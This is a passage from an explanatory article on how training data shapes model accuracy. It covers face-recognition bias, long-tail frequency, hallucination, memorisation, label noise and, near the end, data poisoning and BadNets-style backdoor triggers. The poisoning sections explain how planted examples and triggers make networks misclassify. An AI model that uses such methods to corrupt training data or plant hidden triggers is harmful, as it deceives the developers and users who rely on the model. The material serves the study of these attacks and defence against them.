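At a threshold of 0.9 nobody was falsely matched, but the algorithm missed 8% of the people who were in the database. Police can therefore shrink the gap in false positives by raising the threshold, without changing the network, but they will find fewer suspects. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that police raised the threshold after learning of the problem in 2024, then lowered it again when officers complained about the lost matches.

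The laboratory did not examine Cognitec's training data, and a general shortage of Black faces would explain only part of its results. At a threshold of 0.8, false positives were about 25 times as common for Black women as for Black men, which could result from a shortage of Black women specifically. The age differences are harder to explain this way. People aged 21 to 29 had a false positive rate of 5.2%, compared with 0.1% for those over 41, and young adults are unlikely to be scarce in face datasets. They were common in the custody photos, though, so there were more possible lookalikes in a search for a young person.

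These figures describe version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which police were using when 5.9 was already available. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has chosen a replacement from another company, Idemia, and says the new software can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) also tested Apollo 4, which searches live video. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences at two of the three thresholds considered. That test used the same dataset as the Cognitec one, and with only 401 volunteers it could have missed small differences.

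Such mistakes can send people to jail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026.

### How much of the gap does balanced data close?

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) states that if too few examples cause the accuracy gap between groups, training on balanced data should remove or greatly reduce it. Most datasets are far from balanced. According to *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019), East Asia and India together supplied 8% of common training data for face recognition, although 44% of the world's people lived there. That paper introduced BUPT-Balancedface, a dataset with about 7,000 people in each of four groups: African, Asian, Caucasian and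 Indian.

Kolla and Savadamuthu used it for a controlled experiment. They trained the same type of network on all 15 possible combinations of the four groups, with about 300,000 photos per group. They then tested each network on 12,000 pairs of photos from each group, which it had to classify as showing the same person or different people.

When the training set had no African faces, accuracy was 96.03% on Caucasian pairs and 83.05% on African pairs, a gap of 12.98 points. Adding African faces, so that the set covered all four groups, cut the gap by about 84%, to 2.12 points. This also made the training set a third larger, but size explains little of the improvement. When African faces replaced the Indian ones instead, keeping the total at about 900,000 photos, the gap was still 82% smaller, at 2.32 points.

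The researchers changed only the training photos, so their result is stronger evidence for the shortage explanation than any audit of a finished product. They compared an extreme case, no African faces at all, with an equal share. Most real datasets fall somewhere in between, so balancing them would usually improve accuracy less.

A shortage of data also did more harm in some groups than in others. For each group, the next table compares the network trained on all four groups with one trained on only the other three.

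| Test group | Accuracy, trained on all four groups | Accuracy, trained without this group | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 94.85% | 83.05% | 11.80 |
| Asian | 94.37% | 85.60% | 8.77 |
| Caucasian | 96.97% | 92.08% | 4.89 |
| Indian | 95.48% | 92.05% | 3.43 |

A network trained without any Caucasian faces still classified 92% of Caucasian face pairs correctly. Some groups apparently benefit more from what a network learns about others, or their test pairs are easier. Training on equal numbers of photos from each group cannot remove such differences.

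Image quality may explain part of the accuracy gap that remained after balancing. Asian photos had the lowest average quality score in the training set, and the balanced network was least accurate on Asian pairs. But African photos had the highest average score, and the network was still less accurate on African pairs than on Caucasian and Indian ones. Kolla and Savadamuthu also warn that the scores come from another network, which may itself be biased.

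Labels can also be less accurate for one group than for another. The builders of BUPT-Balancedface sorted people into groups using recorded nationalities and a commercial face-analysis service. Their main source had only 2,000 Indians and 5,000 Asians, so they needed photos from elsewhere. If those photos are labelled less accurately, the network gets worse information about these groups, even when every group is the same size. Each wrong label also matters more in a small group. Five mislabelled pictures would be 9% of the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, but only 0.1% of the whole set.

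Training data with equal shares of each group does not always give the best results. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) varied the shares of four racial groups step by step. The equal mix gave neither the highest average accuracy nor the smallest differences in accuracy between groups. For every group, the best results tended to come from mixing photos of Caucasian and African people.

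A large unbalanced dataset can produce higher accuracy for every group than a small balanced one. Kolla and Savadamuthu trained a sixteenth network on MS1MV3, which has about 5 million photos, 76.3% of them of Caucasian people and 2.6% of Indian people. This network was more accurate than the balanced network on all four groups. Accuracy on Indian pairs rose from 95.48% to 97.32%, although MS1MV3 has only about 130,000 Indian photos, less than half as many as the balanced set.

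Whether the larger dataset is also fairer depends on the measure. The gap in error rate between African and Caucasian pairs was about the same, at 2.27 percentage points with the larger dataset and 2.12 with the balanced one. But the error rate on African pairs was 3.3 times the rate on Caucasian pairs with the larger dataset, compared with 1.7 times with the balanced one. The larger dataset still gave a lower error rate on African pairs, 3.25% compared with 5.15%.

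## How often must something appear in the data before a model gets it right?

MS1MV3, the large face dataset with a small share of Indian people, still had about 130,000 photos of them. Most things in a large dataset have far fewer examples. Researchers have compared how often particular objects and facts appear in training data with how accurately models handle them, and have found no fixed number of examples at which a model becomes reliable. Accuracy rises gradually, and each further improvement takes many more examples than the one before.

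### The long tail

In most large collections, a few things appear very often and a great many appear rarely. Researchers call the rare ones the long tail because a graph of how often each thing appears, sorted from most to least common, falls steeply and then continues almost flat for a long way.

A standard model of this pattern is the Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the item at rank $i$ is proportional to $1/i$. Suppose there are 50,000 kinds of thing and someone takes 50,000 photos at random. The most common kind would supply about 4,400 photos and the hundredth about 44. Any given one of the rarest 40,000 kinds would probably not appear. Yet together those 40,000 kinds would account for about 14% of new photos, so a model that could not handle them would often be wrong.

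The tail is hard to remove by collecting data more carefully. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the builders of MetaCLIP, a model similar to CLIP, tried to balance their training set. They used 500,000 search phrases and kept at most 20,000 images for each. This cap reduced the number of images for common phrases but added none for rare ones. The average was still only about 1,200 images per phrase, and more than half of the phrases had fewer than 50, including "tailed frog" and "poke bonnet", a traditional hat.

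### Accuracy rises with the logarithm of frequency

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much frequency matters for models that learn from captioned images. They took 4,029 concepts, such as objects, scenes and activities, from 27 test datasets. They counted an image-caption pair towards a concept only if the caption contained the concept's name and an image-tagging program found the concept in the picture. Captions alone would have been misleading, because the caption and the picture had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the training dataset.

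The researchers did this for five pretraining datasets with 3 million to 400 million pairs, and tested 34 models trained on them. Ten were CLIP models, and 24 generated images from descriptions. The tests were "zero-shot", meaning that the models received no extra training for the task. The usual explanation for success on such tests is that a model can handle concepts it has not seen. Udandarao and colleagues found that success depended heavily on how often the concept had appeared in pretraining. The relationship was roughly log-linear:

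$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples of the concept, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between models and tests. Multiplying $n$ by ten always adds $b$ to the accuracy. The next table uses invented values, with 30% accuracy at 100 examples and $b$ equal to 10 percentage points.

| Examples of the concept | Accuracy | Extra examples needed for the last 10 points |
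|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |

With these values, doubling the number of examples adds only about 3 points, whatever the starting number. Adding 900 photos would make a large difference for a rare concept, but would add less than half a point for one that already has 10,000.

The researchers tested whether common concepts do better only because a large training set is more likely to contain near copies of the test images. They removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a dataset of 200 million. Accuracy fell, but the log-linear trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts. These checks make frequency a more convincing cause, although nobody added examples of a single concept and measured the improvement. The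 formula is also only a fit to the observed range. It cannot hold indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and in some tests accuracy dipped slightly for the most common concepts.

The researchers then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tried were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. Rarity may not explain the whole drop, because small brown snakes are hard to tell apart even with plenty of photos.

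Parashar and colleagues report that CLIP models classified 60% to 80% of ImageNet photos correctly overall, but for more than ten of the 1,000 classes, including the night snake, they classified less than 10% correctly. The researchers counted concepts by a different method, searching captions for synonyms and using a language model to discard irrelevant matches such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". They too found that accuracy rose with frequency.

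A model trained on many images of an object can still do badly when a user calls the object by a name that is rare in the training captions. "ATM" appears about ten times as often as "cash machine" in the LAION captions, and a CLIP-style model recognised the machines better when researchers used the more common name.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe current systems. The more powerful CLIP models were already narrowing the gap between their scores on the rare-concept test and on ImageNet. But different web datasets tend to lack the same concepts. Among four of the datasets that Udandarao and colleagues examined, concept frequencies had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding another web dataset therefore mostly adds more examples of concepts that are already common.

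### Rare facts in language models

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found a similar relationship for facts. They gave language models trivia questions and counted the training documents relevant to each one. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. They used a program that recognises names to search 2.1 terabytes of text for these documents.

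The largest model with public training text was BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose by roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents, from 25% for questions with about ten to above 55% for those with about 10,000. These counts overstate how many documents answer the question, because many mention two names without connecting them. When the researchers read 300 of the documents counted as relevant, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

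The questions about obscure facts do not seem to have been harder in themselves. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the pattern for models without the text. Language models given the right Wikipedia paragraph also did better on rare facts than on common ones. The models could use the information when given it, so they must have had trouble learning it from pretraining.

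For a more direct test, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong. Deleting the documents also cut the training text by about 30%, which made the second model slightly worse overall and probably exaggerates the effect a little. The experiment is still much better evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone.

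Larger models knew more rare facts, but not enough to close the gap. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for the BLOOM family and estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is more than five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, though the paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller. Neither figure is a useful forecast, because the trend comes from models trained in one way in 2022. Many current systems can also search the web instead of relying on what they memorised.

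### Why does a missing fact become a false answer?

When a model has not learned a fact, it often makes up an answer instead of responding "I don't know". Researchers call this a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

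The paper proves that pretraining leads to a minimum rate of false answers about facts of this kind, even if every statement in the training text is true. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model can learn only the birthdays stated in its training text. Suppose that text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The share of statements that occur once, 20% here, is called the singleton rate. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the probability that the next birthday statement from the same source is about someone the text has not covered.

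A model trained to imitate this text will therefore produce birthdays for people it knows nothing about roughly 20% of the time. The text usually gives a date and seldom says "I don't know", so the model gives a date too. It will be right about once in 365 attempts. The theorem states the minimum error rate more exactly, and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

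Here $s$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the minimum is about 18% minus $\delta$. With a million statements, the third term is much larger and the minimum falls below 8%. The paper's rule of thumb, that a model should get at least 20% wrong when the singleton rate is 20%, omits these corrections.

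The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. For the theorem, a language model is calibrated if the statements it assigns high probability are about as common in its output as in the training text. Standard pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because rescaling a badly calibrated model's probabilities could by itself lower its loss.

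Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the bound, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They trained very simple language models on 10,000 statements about films, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements the models produced rose from about 0% to about 50%. It did not reach 100% partly because the models also became less well calibrated, which lowers the minimum share of false statements that the bound predicts.

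The two researchers then deliberately made calibration worse by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight tests on larger language models. The facts seen once were no more common than before, so a shortage of data does not by itself determine the rate of false answers.

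Kalai and colleagues argue, against some other writers, that hallucinations are inevitable only in models straight out of pretraining. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could teach a language model to do the same when it lacks an answer, but they argue that current tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. On this account, the scoring helps to explain why a model gives a birthday even when missing data has kept it from learning the right one.

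The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, with no pattern that would help a model infer an answer it has not read. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that science is different, because known results make some new claims more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Models whose training sets had a higher share of facts that appeared only once made more correct proposals that were not in the training data. They do not dispute that such models also produce falsehoods. In their theory, if half of the plausible new claims are true, a model makes one false claim for every discovery.

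The theorem holds for birthdays and similar facts, but it gives only a minimum error rate. BLOOM got about three-quarters of the questions wrong even when there were ten relevant documents for each, so real models also fail on facts that appear several times in their training data.

### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

A model cannot learn much of a pattern from a single example, but it can memorise the answer. The experiment with random labels showed that networks can do this. Researchers long treated memorisation as a fault, but Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the most accurate possible learner has to memorise when the data have a long tail of rare cases.

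He defines memorisation of an example by comparing training with it and training without it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{label } y_i \text{ for } x_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{label } y_i \text{ for } x_i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

The probabilities account for randomness in training, such as the starting weights. The score is close to 0 for a typical photo of a dog, because the network learns to label it correctly from the other dog photos. It is close to 1 for a photo that the network labels correctly only if that photo was in the training set.

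Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles and against different backgrounds. He assumes that a learner often cannot classify a subgroup until it has been trained on at least one example. In a Zipf distribution like the one above, with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 photos, about 17% of the photos (8,500) would be the only one from their subgroup. A subgroup that appears once in the training set makes up, on average, about one in 106,000 new photos, but 8,500 such subgroups together make up about 8%. A learner that ignored its single examples and guessed among ten classes would misclassify nine-tenths of the new photos from these subgroups, which adds about 7 percentage points to its test error. The lowest achievable error in this example is about 15%.

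Ideally, the learner would memorise only the useful examples, but it cannot identify them. One photo might show a bird from a species that makes up one in 50,000 new photos, so memorising it will help. Another might show a bird half hidden by a camera strap and resemble nothing the model will see again. Each appears once, and the learner cannot tell from the training set which subgroup is more common. Memorising the atypical photo does little harm to accuracy, and ignoring the species would do more, so the best policy is to memorise both.

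The argument also applies when some labels are wrong. If 5% of single-example subgroups have a wrong label, a learner that memorises every label gets 95% of those subgroups right, while one that ignores the labels has to guess. Memorising is the better choice as long as the given label is more likely to be right than any other. In a large subgroup the learner can do better, because it can identify a wrong label by comparing it with hundreds of correct ones.

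Feldman's result depends on a simplified model of data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets, and that memorisation can make a model worse if many labels are wrong. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

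### What happened when researchers removed memorised examples

Feldman's theory predicts that deleting memorised examples makes a network less accurate. To test this, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, first had to find the memorised examples. Leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, each on a random 70% of the training photos. For every photo, they then compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it.

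About 32% of the ImageNet photos had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorised photos therefore helped accuracy more than average, even though some had wrong labels. The difference is fairly small and does not show that every memorised photo was useful.

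The researchers next searched CIFAR-100 for memorised training photos that made a large difference to a particular test photo of the same class. They found 1,015 such pairs, which included 888 of the 10,000 test photos. For 774 of those 888 test photos, only one training photo had a large effect. This is what the theory predicts if many subgroups have a single representative.

| CIFAR-100 training set | Accuracy on all test photos | Accuracy on the 888 affected photos |
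|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.06% | 72.14% |
| Without the influential memorised photos | 73.52% | 45.38% |

The researchers removed at most 1,015 of the 50,000 training photos, about 2%. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from the 888 test photos, so the removed examples had helped with those photos and little else. The drop in the last column is large partly because the researchers picked the test photos that depended most on a single training example. This selection does not inflate the overall loss of 2.54 points.

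Some of the benefit also comes from a flaw in CIFAR-100, which contains many near copies and photos from the same series. The pairs with the strongest effects were mostly of this kind. Memorising a near copy of a test photo improves the score but would seldom help with new photos in real use. More than 80% of the effects were weaker, and those pairs support the theory better because they usually showed similar but separate scenes.

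### A rare example and a wrong one look alike

Feldman and Zhang found that the photos with the highest memorisation scores included both unusual but correct examples and ambiguous or mislabelled ones. The score measures how poorly the rest of the data predict a photo's label, so it is high for both kinds. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, likewise describes mislabelled examples as statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups.

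If a training set's only photo of a Shiba Inu is labeled "fox", the network has no other Shibas to compare it with. A correctly labeled photo of an unfamiliar breed would look just as odd among thousands of ordinary dogs, so oddness alone doesn't reveal the error. Similarly, if only one web page gives a person's birthday, a language model has no second page that could expose a mistake.

Rules that make a learner discount unusual examples therefore discard good data along with the bad. Some privacy methods have this effect because they limit how much a network can learn from any one example. Feldman cites networks trained this way that reached 82.7% accuracy on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training. Other work he cites found that accuracy fell more for subgroups with fewer examples.

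Telling a rare true example from a false one requires information from outside the training set, such as a birth certificate or the judgment of an expert who knows the breed. Without it, the network is likely to treat a single false example planted in an empty part of the data like a rare true one.

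## How do wrong or planted examples change what a classifier learns?

When a class has hundreds of correct examples, a few accidental errors often do little harm. The damage depends more on which labels are wrong than on how many, and an attacker can choose which to corrupt.

### How many labels are wrong?

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so a program flagged the examples whose labels disagreed most strongly with a trained model's predictions. Five paid online workers then looked at each flagged example, or at each of a random sample in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average,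 51% of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard. The table gives eight of the ten results.

| Dataset | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photos, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.35% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photos, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photos, 100 classes | 5.85% |
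| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 10.12% |

The average for all ten was 3.3%. This is a minimum, because nobody checked the labels that the program had not flagged.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) has since roughly doubled the earlier figure for ImageNet. Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 photos in the validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. In roughly 8% of the photos, the label named the wrong class out of 1,000, and another 3.8% showed nothing from any class. Some mistakes were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Others were harder to confirm. The annotators established that a "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake, by tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

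*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reviews earlier counts of ImageNet's label errors and estimates that about 20% of the labels are wrong. Estimates vary partly because a third of the photos show objects from several classes, and researchers have to decide when a single label for such a photo is wrong.

Wrong labels are especially common among photos that models tend to misclassify. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a test built from pictures that earlier models had misclassified. Of the 5,464 ImageNet photos it could check, 32% had no correct label, so a model's right answer on those photos counts as an error.

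These counts are all for test data. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training photos, which differ somewhat from the validation photos. Training labels made by a similar process probably have similar kinds of errors, but the rate could be higher or lower.

### Why random errors do limited harm

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how much random label noise a network can tolerate. They gave networks each MNIST digit once with its correct label and up to 100 more times with labels drawn at random. Even with 100 random labels for every correct one, the best network classified 91% of the test digits correctly.

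Counting the labels for a single handwritten 7 helps explain the result. Among the 100 random labels, each digit appears about ten times. Adding the one guaranteed correct label gives about eleven labels of "7" and ten of every other digit. A network that minimises its loss on this data gives "7" a probability of 11/101, or 10.9%, and each other digit 9.9%. Its confidence is very low, but "7" still has the highest probability, so its answer is right. In the earlier experiment with only random labels, the correct label had no such lead.

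The same reasoning gives a general limit. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other $K-1$ classes. The correct label is the most common one as long as

$$1-\eta > \frac{\eta}{K-1} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \eta < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, as the training set grows indefinitely, certain networks approach the best accuracy any classifier could achieve, provided the share of wrong labels stays below a limit. That limit is 50% with two classes and 90% with ten. The noisiest MNIST data, with about 90 wrong labels in every 101, was just inside the ten-class limit.

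Training also averages out random errors, because each change to the weights combines the corrections for a whole batch of examples. The corrections from randomly wrong labels point in different directions and largely cancel, while those from correct labels point in similar directions and add up. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made a network more tolerant of noise, as expected from this averaging. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

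Wrong labels can do more harm in real datasets, because random errors cancel out only over many examples. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty, so the whole training set had to grow from 22,000 examples to 510,000. Rolnick and colleagues added these wrong labels without removing any correct ones. In practice, each mislabelled photo takes the place of a correctly labelled one, and they found that losing correct examples did more harm than gaining wrong ones. Noise also did more harm on harder tasks. With ten random labels for each correct one, the best network reached 85% on CIFAR-10.

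Some labelling errors reduce accuracy less than you would expect from the error rate. When the researchers added randomly labelled pictures of things outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy fell about half as much as when they mislabelled CIFAR-10's own photos. The same may be true of the ImageNet photos that show nothing from any class, if the training set contains similar ones.

### Why systematic errors do more

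It takes fewer label errors to outnumber the correct label when the errors all give the same wrong class. If labellers mistake huskies for wolves and for nothing else, "wolf" becomes the most common label for huskies once more than 50% of the labels are wrong, however many other classes there are. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, "husky" would remain the most common label until 90% were wrong.

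Rolnick and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST with twenty noisy labels for each correct one, gradually concentrating the errors on particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one, and then it fell.

The 50% limit applies separately to every kind of example that a network can distinguish. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 dog photos in a dataset show huskies, and the labellers call every husky a wolf. Only 1% of the dog labels are wrong, but the network learns to misclassify nearly all huskies. A dataset in which 20% of the dog labels are wrong at random could produce a better classifier. An average error rate such as 3.3% therefore gives little idea of how much harm the errors do.

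Northcutt and colleagues concluded from the workers' answers that most of the errors in the test sets they studied were systematic. People confuse things that look alike, so a tiger is more likely to be mislabeled "cheetah" than "CD player".

Networks learn labelling mistakes, and larger networks learn them better. On mislabelled test photos, larger networks predicted the original wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. The networks had not trained on these photos, so they had probably learned the same mistakes from the training set. Correcting the labels did not change which models ranked highest on the standard tests. But ResNet-18, a small network, would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if mislabelled photos became 6% more prevalent. A company with a noisy dataset could therefore choose the worse model because it scores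 higher on faulty test labels.

The recount by Volkov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 91.4% on the corrected validation set, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 77.6%. But on single-class photos whose original label was wrong, EVA-02 got only 36% right and GPT-5.4 got 46%. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two models differ in many other ways. The most likely reason EVA-02 did worse on these photos is that it had learned ImageNet's mistakes along with its correct labels.

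### How one planted example moves a boundary

An attacker can do more damage than random mislabelling would. Suppose a classifier sorts items into "low" and "high" using a single number. It averages each class's training examples and sets its threshold midway between the two averages. With nine low examples at 0 and nine high examples at 10, the threshold is 5.

Suppose the attacker adds one example at 60 and labels it "low". The average of the low class rises to 60/10 = 6, and the threshold moves to (6 + 10)/2 = 8. The classifier now labels a new item at 7 "low", although 7 is much closer to the high examples.

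| Added example, labelled "low" | Average of the low class | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5 |
| at 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| at 60 | 6 | 8 |
| at 100 | 10 | 10 |

The second row shows the effect of an ordinary labelling mistake, such as marking a tenth high example "low". The mistake moves the threshold by half a point. The attacker's example moves it six times as far, because the attacker chose the value as well as the label.

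After the attack at 60, the classifier still sorts all eighteen original examples correctly, and it would make no errors on a test set of items at 0 and 10. A more extreme planted example has a larger effect but is easier to discover, since anyone who plots the data will notice a "low" example at 60. A larger dataset weakens the attack. With ninety examples in each class, the same planted example would move the threshold only to about 5.3.

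Neural networks do not average their inputs in this way, so a photo with extreme values would not necessarily cause one to make errors. But the attacker still chooses examples for their effect on the trained model.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Researchers describe data poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker chooses the examples to plant, and the developer trains a model on them together with the clean data. The attacker's success depends on how the finished model behaves, so the attacker has to anticipate the result of the training. In symbols:

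$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; A\big(\theta^*(P)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, D \cup P)$$

$D$ is the clean training set, and $P$ is the set of planted examples. $\mathcal{C}$ contains every $P$ the attacker could choose, for instance every set of up to fifty photos that look normal. The right-hand side is ordinary training, which searches for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest loss $L$ on the combined data. $\theta^*(P)$ denotes the resulting weights, and $A$ measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. In the threshold example, $P$ is the example at 60, training means computing two averages, and $A$ is the height of the threshold.

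The developer solves the inner problem as usual, unaware of $P$. The attacker's outer problem is much harder. Comparing two sets of poison exactly requires training the model twice, and improving one step by step requires knowing how each small change to a planted example alters the final weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the exact problem as intractable for deep networks. Classical methods worked so badly on deep networks that some researchers concluded in 2017 that neural networks were more resilient to poisoning than other models. Later attacks on them use approximations.

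### What an attacker can aim for

The measure $A$ can stand for different goals, the simplest of which is to make the model less accurate on everything. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, did this to a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. They trained it on 100 MNIST images to distinguish pairs of digits, such as 7 and 1.

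The researchers started with a mislabeled digit and repeatedly changed its pixels in whatever direction raised the classifier's error. For this type of model, they could calculate that direction from the mathematics of its solution. In the runs they illustrate, a single planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, a larger increase than the wrong label alone had caused. As the pixels changed, a digit that began as a 7 came to look more like a 1.

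Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the training data and the learning method, so their results describe a worst case. Their training sets were also tiny, and the effect varied a lot between runs. An attack on overall accuracy is easy to notice because the developer will see the model perform worse in tests.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden can aim to have just one input misclassified. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. Ruining the whole filter would attract attention and not help the retailer. An attacker who controls the labels can simply add the chosen email to the training set, label it "spam" and rely on the network to memorise it. Performance on all other emails hardly changes, so an ordinary test is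 unlikely to reveal the attack.

A backdoor affects many inputs, but only when they contain the trigger. The best-known early demonstration is *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They used a network that sorted a dataset of 8,612 pictures of American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added copies of the stop-sign pictures with a small sticker on the sign, labelled as speed limits, and trained a separate network for each of three sticker designs.

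| Sticker | Average accuracy on signs without it | Stop signs with it classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal network) | 90.0% | not tested |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photo of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photo, but it shows that a trigger can work on a real object as well as in a dataset's edited pictures.

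The network learns a backdoor for the same reason it learns a shortcut. In the poisoned data, a stop sign with a sticker always has the label "speed limit", so the sticker predicts the label perfectly. Stop signs without a sticker keep their correct label, so training still teaches the network to recognize them. In the road-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of units that became active only when the trigger was present.

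The averages in the table don't show that the network with the bomb trigger correctly classified only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the normal network. A test broken down by class might therefore have raised suspicion. The drop was smaller for the networks with the other two triggers.

The backdoor partly survived further training. After the researchers retrained the last layers of a poisoned network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, it was slightly more accurate on ordinary signs than a normal network retrained the same way. Adding the trigger reduced the poisoned network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, but reduced the normal network's by only 2.5 points.

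Gu and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker, a dishonest company that trains the network for a customer. Such a company can change the training settings as well as the data, and the researchers had to change both in some of their experiments on handwritten digits. Someone who can only slip pictures into another person's dataset has less control. The researchers cite one digit experiment as an example of a low share of poisoned images, but even there the share was as much as 10% of the training data. Other attacks needed far fewer poisoned examples. Shafahi and colleagues mention a 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues that used about 50.

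### How correctly labelled photos can poison

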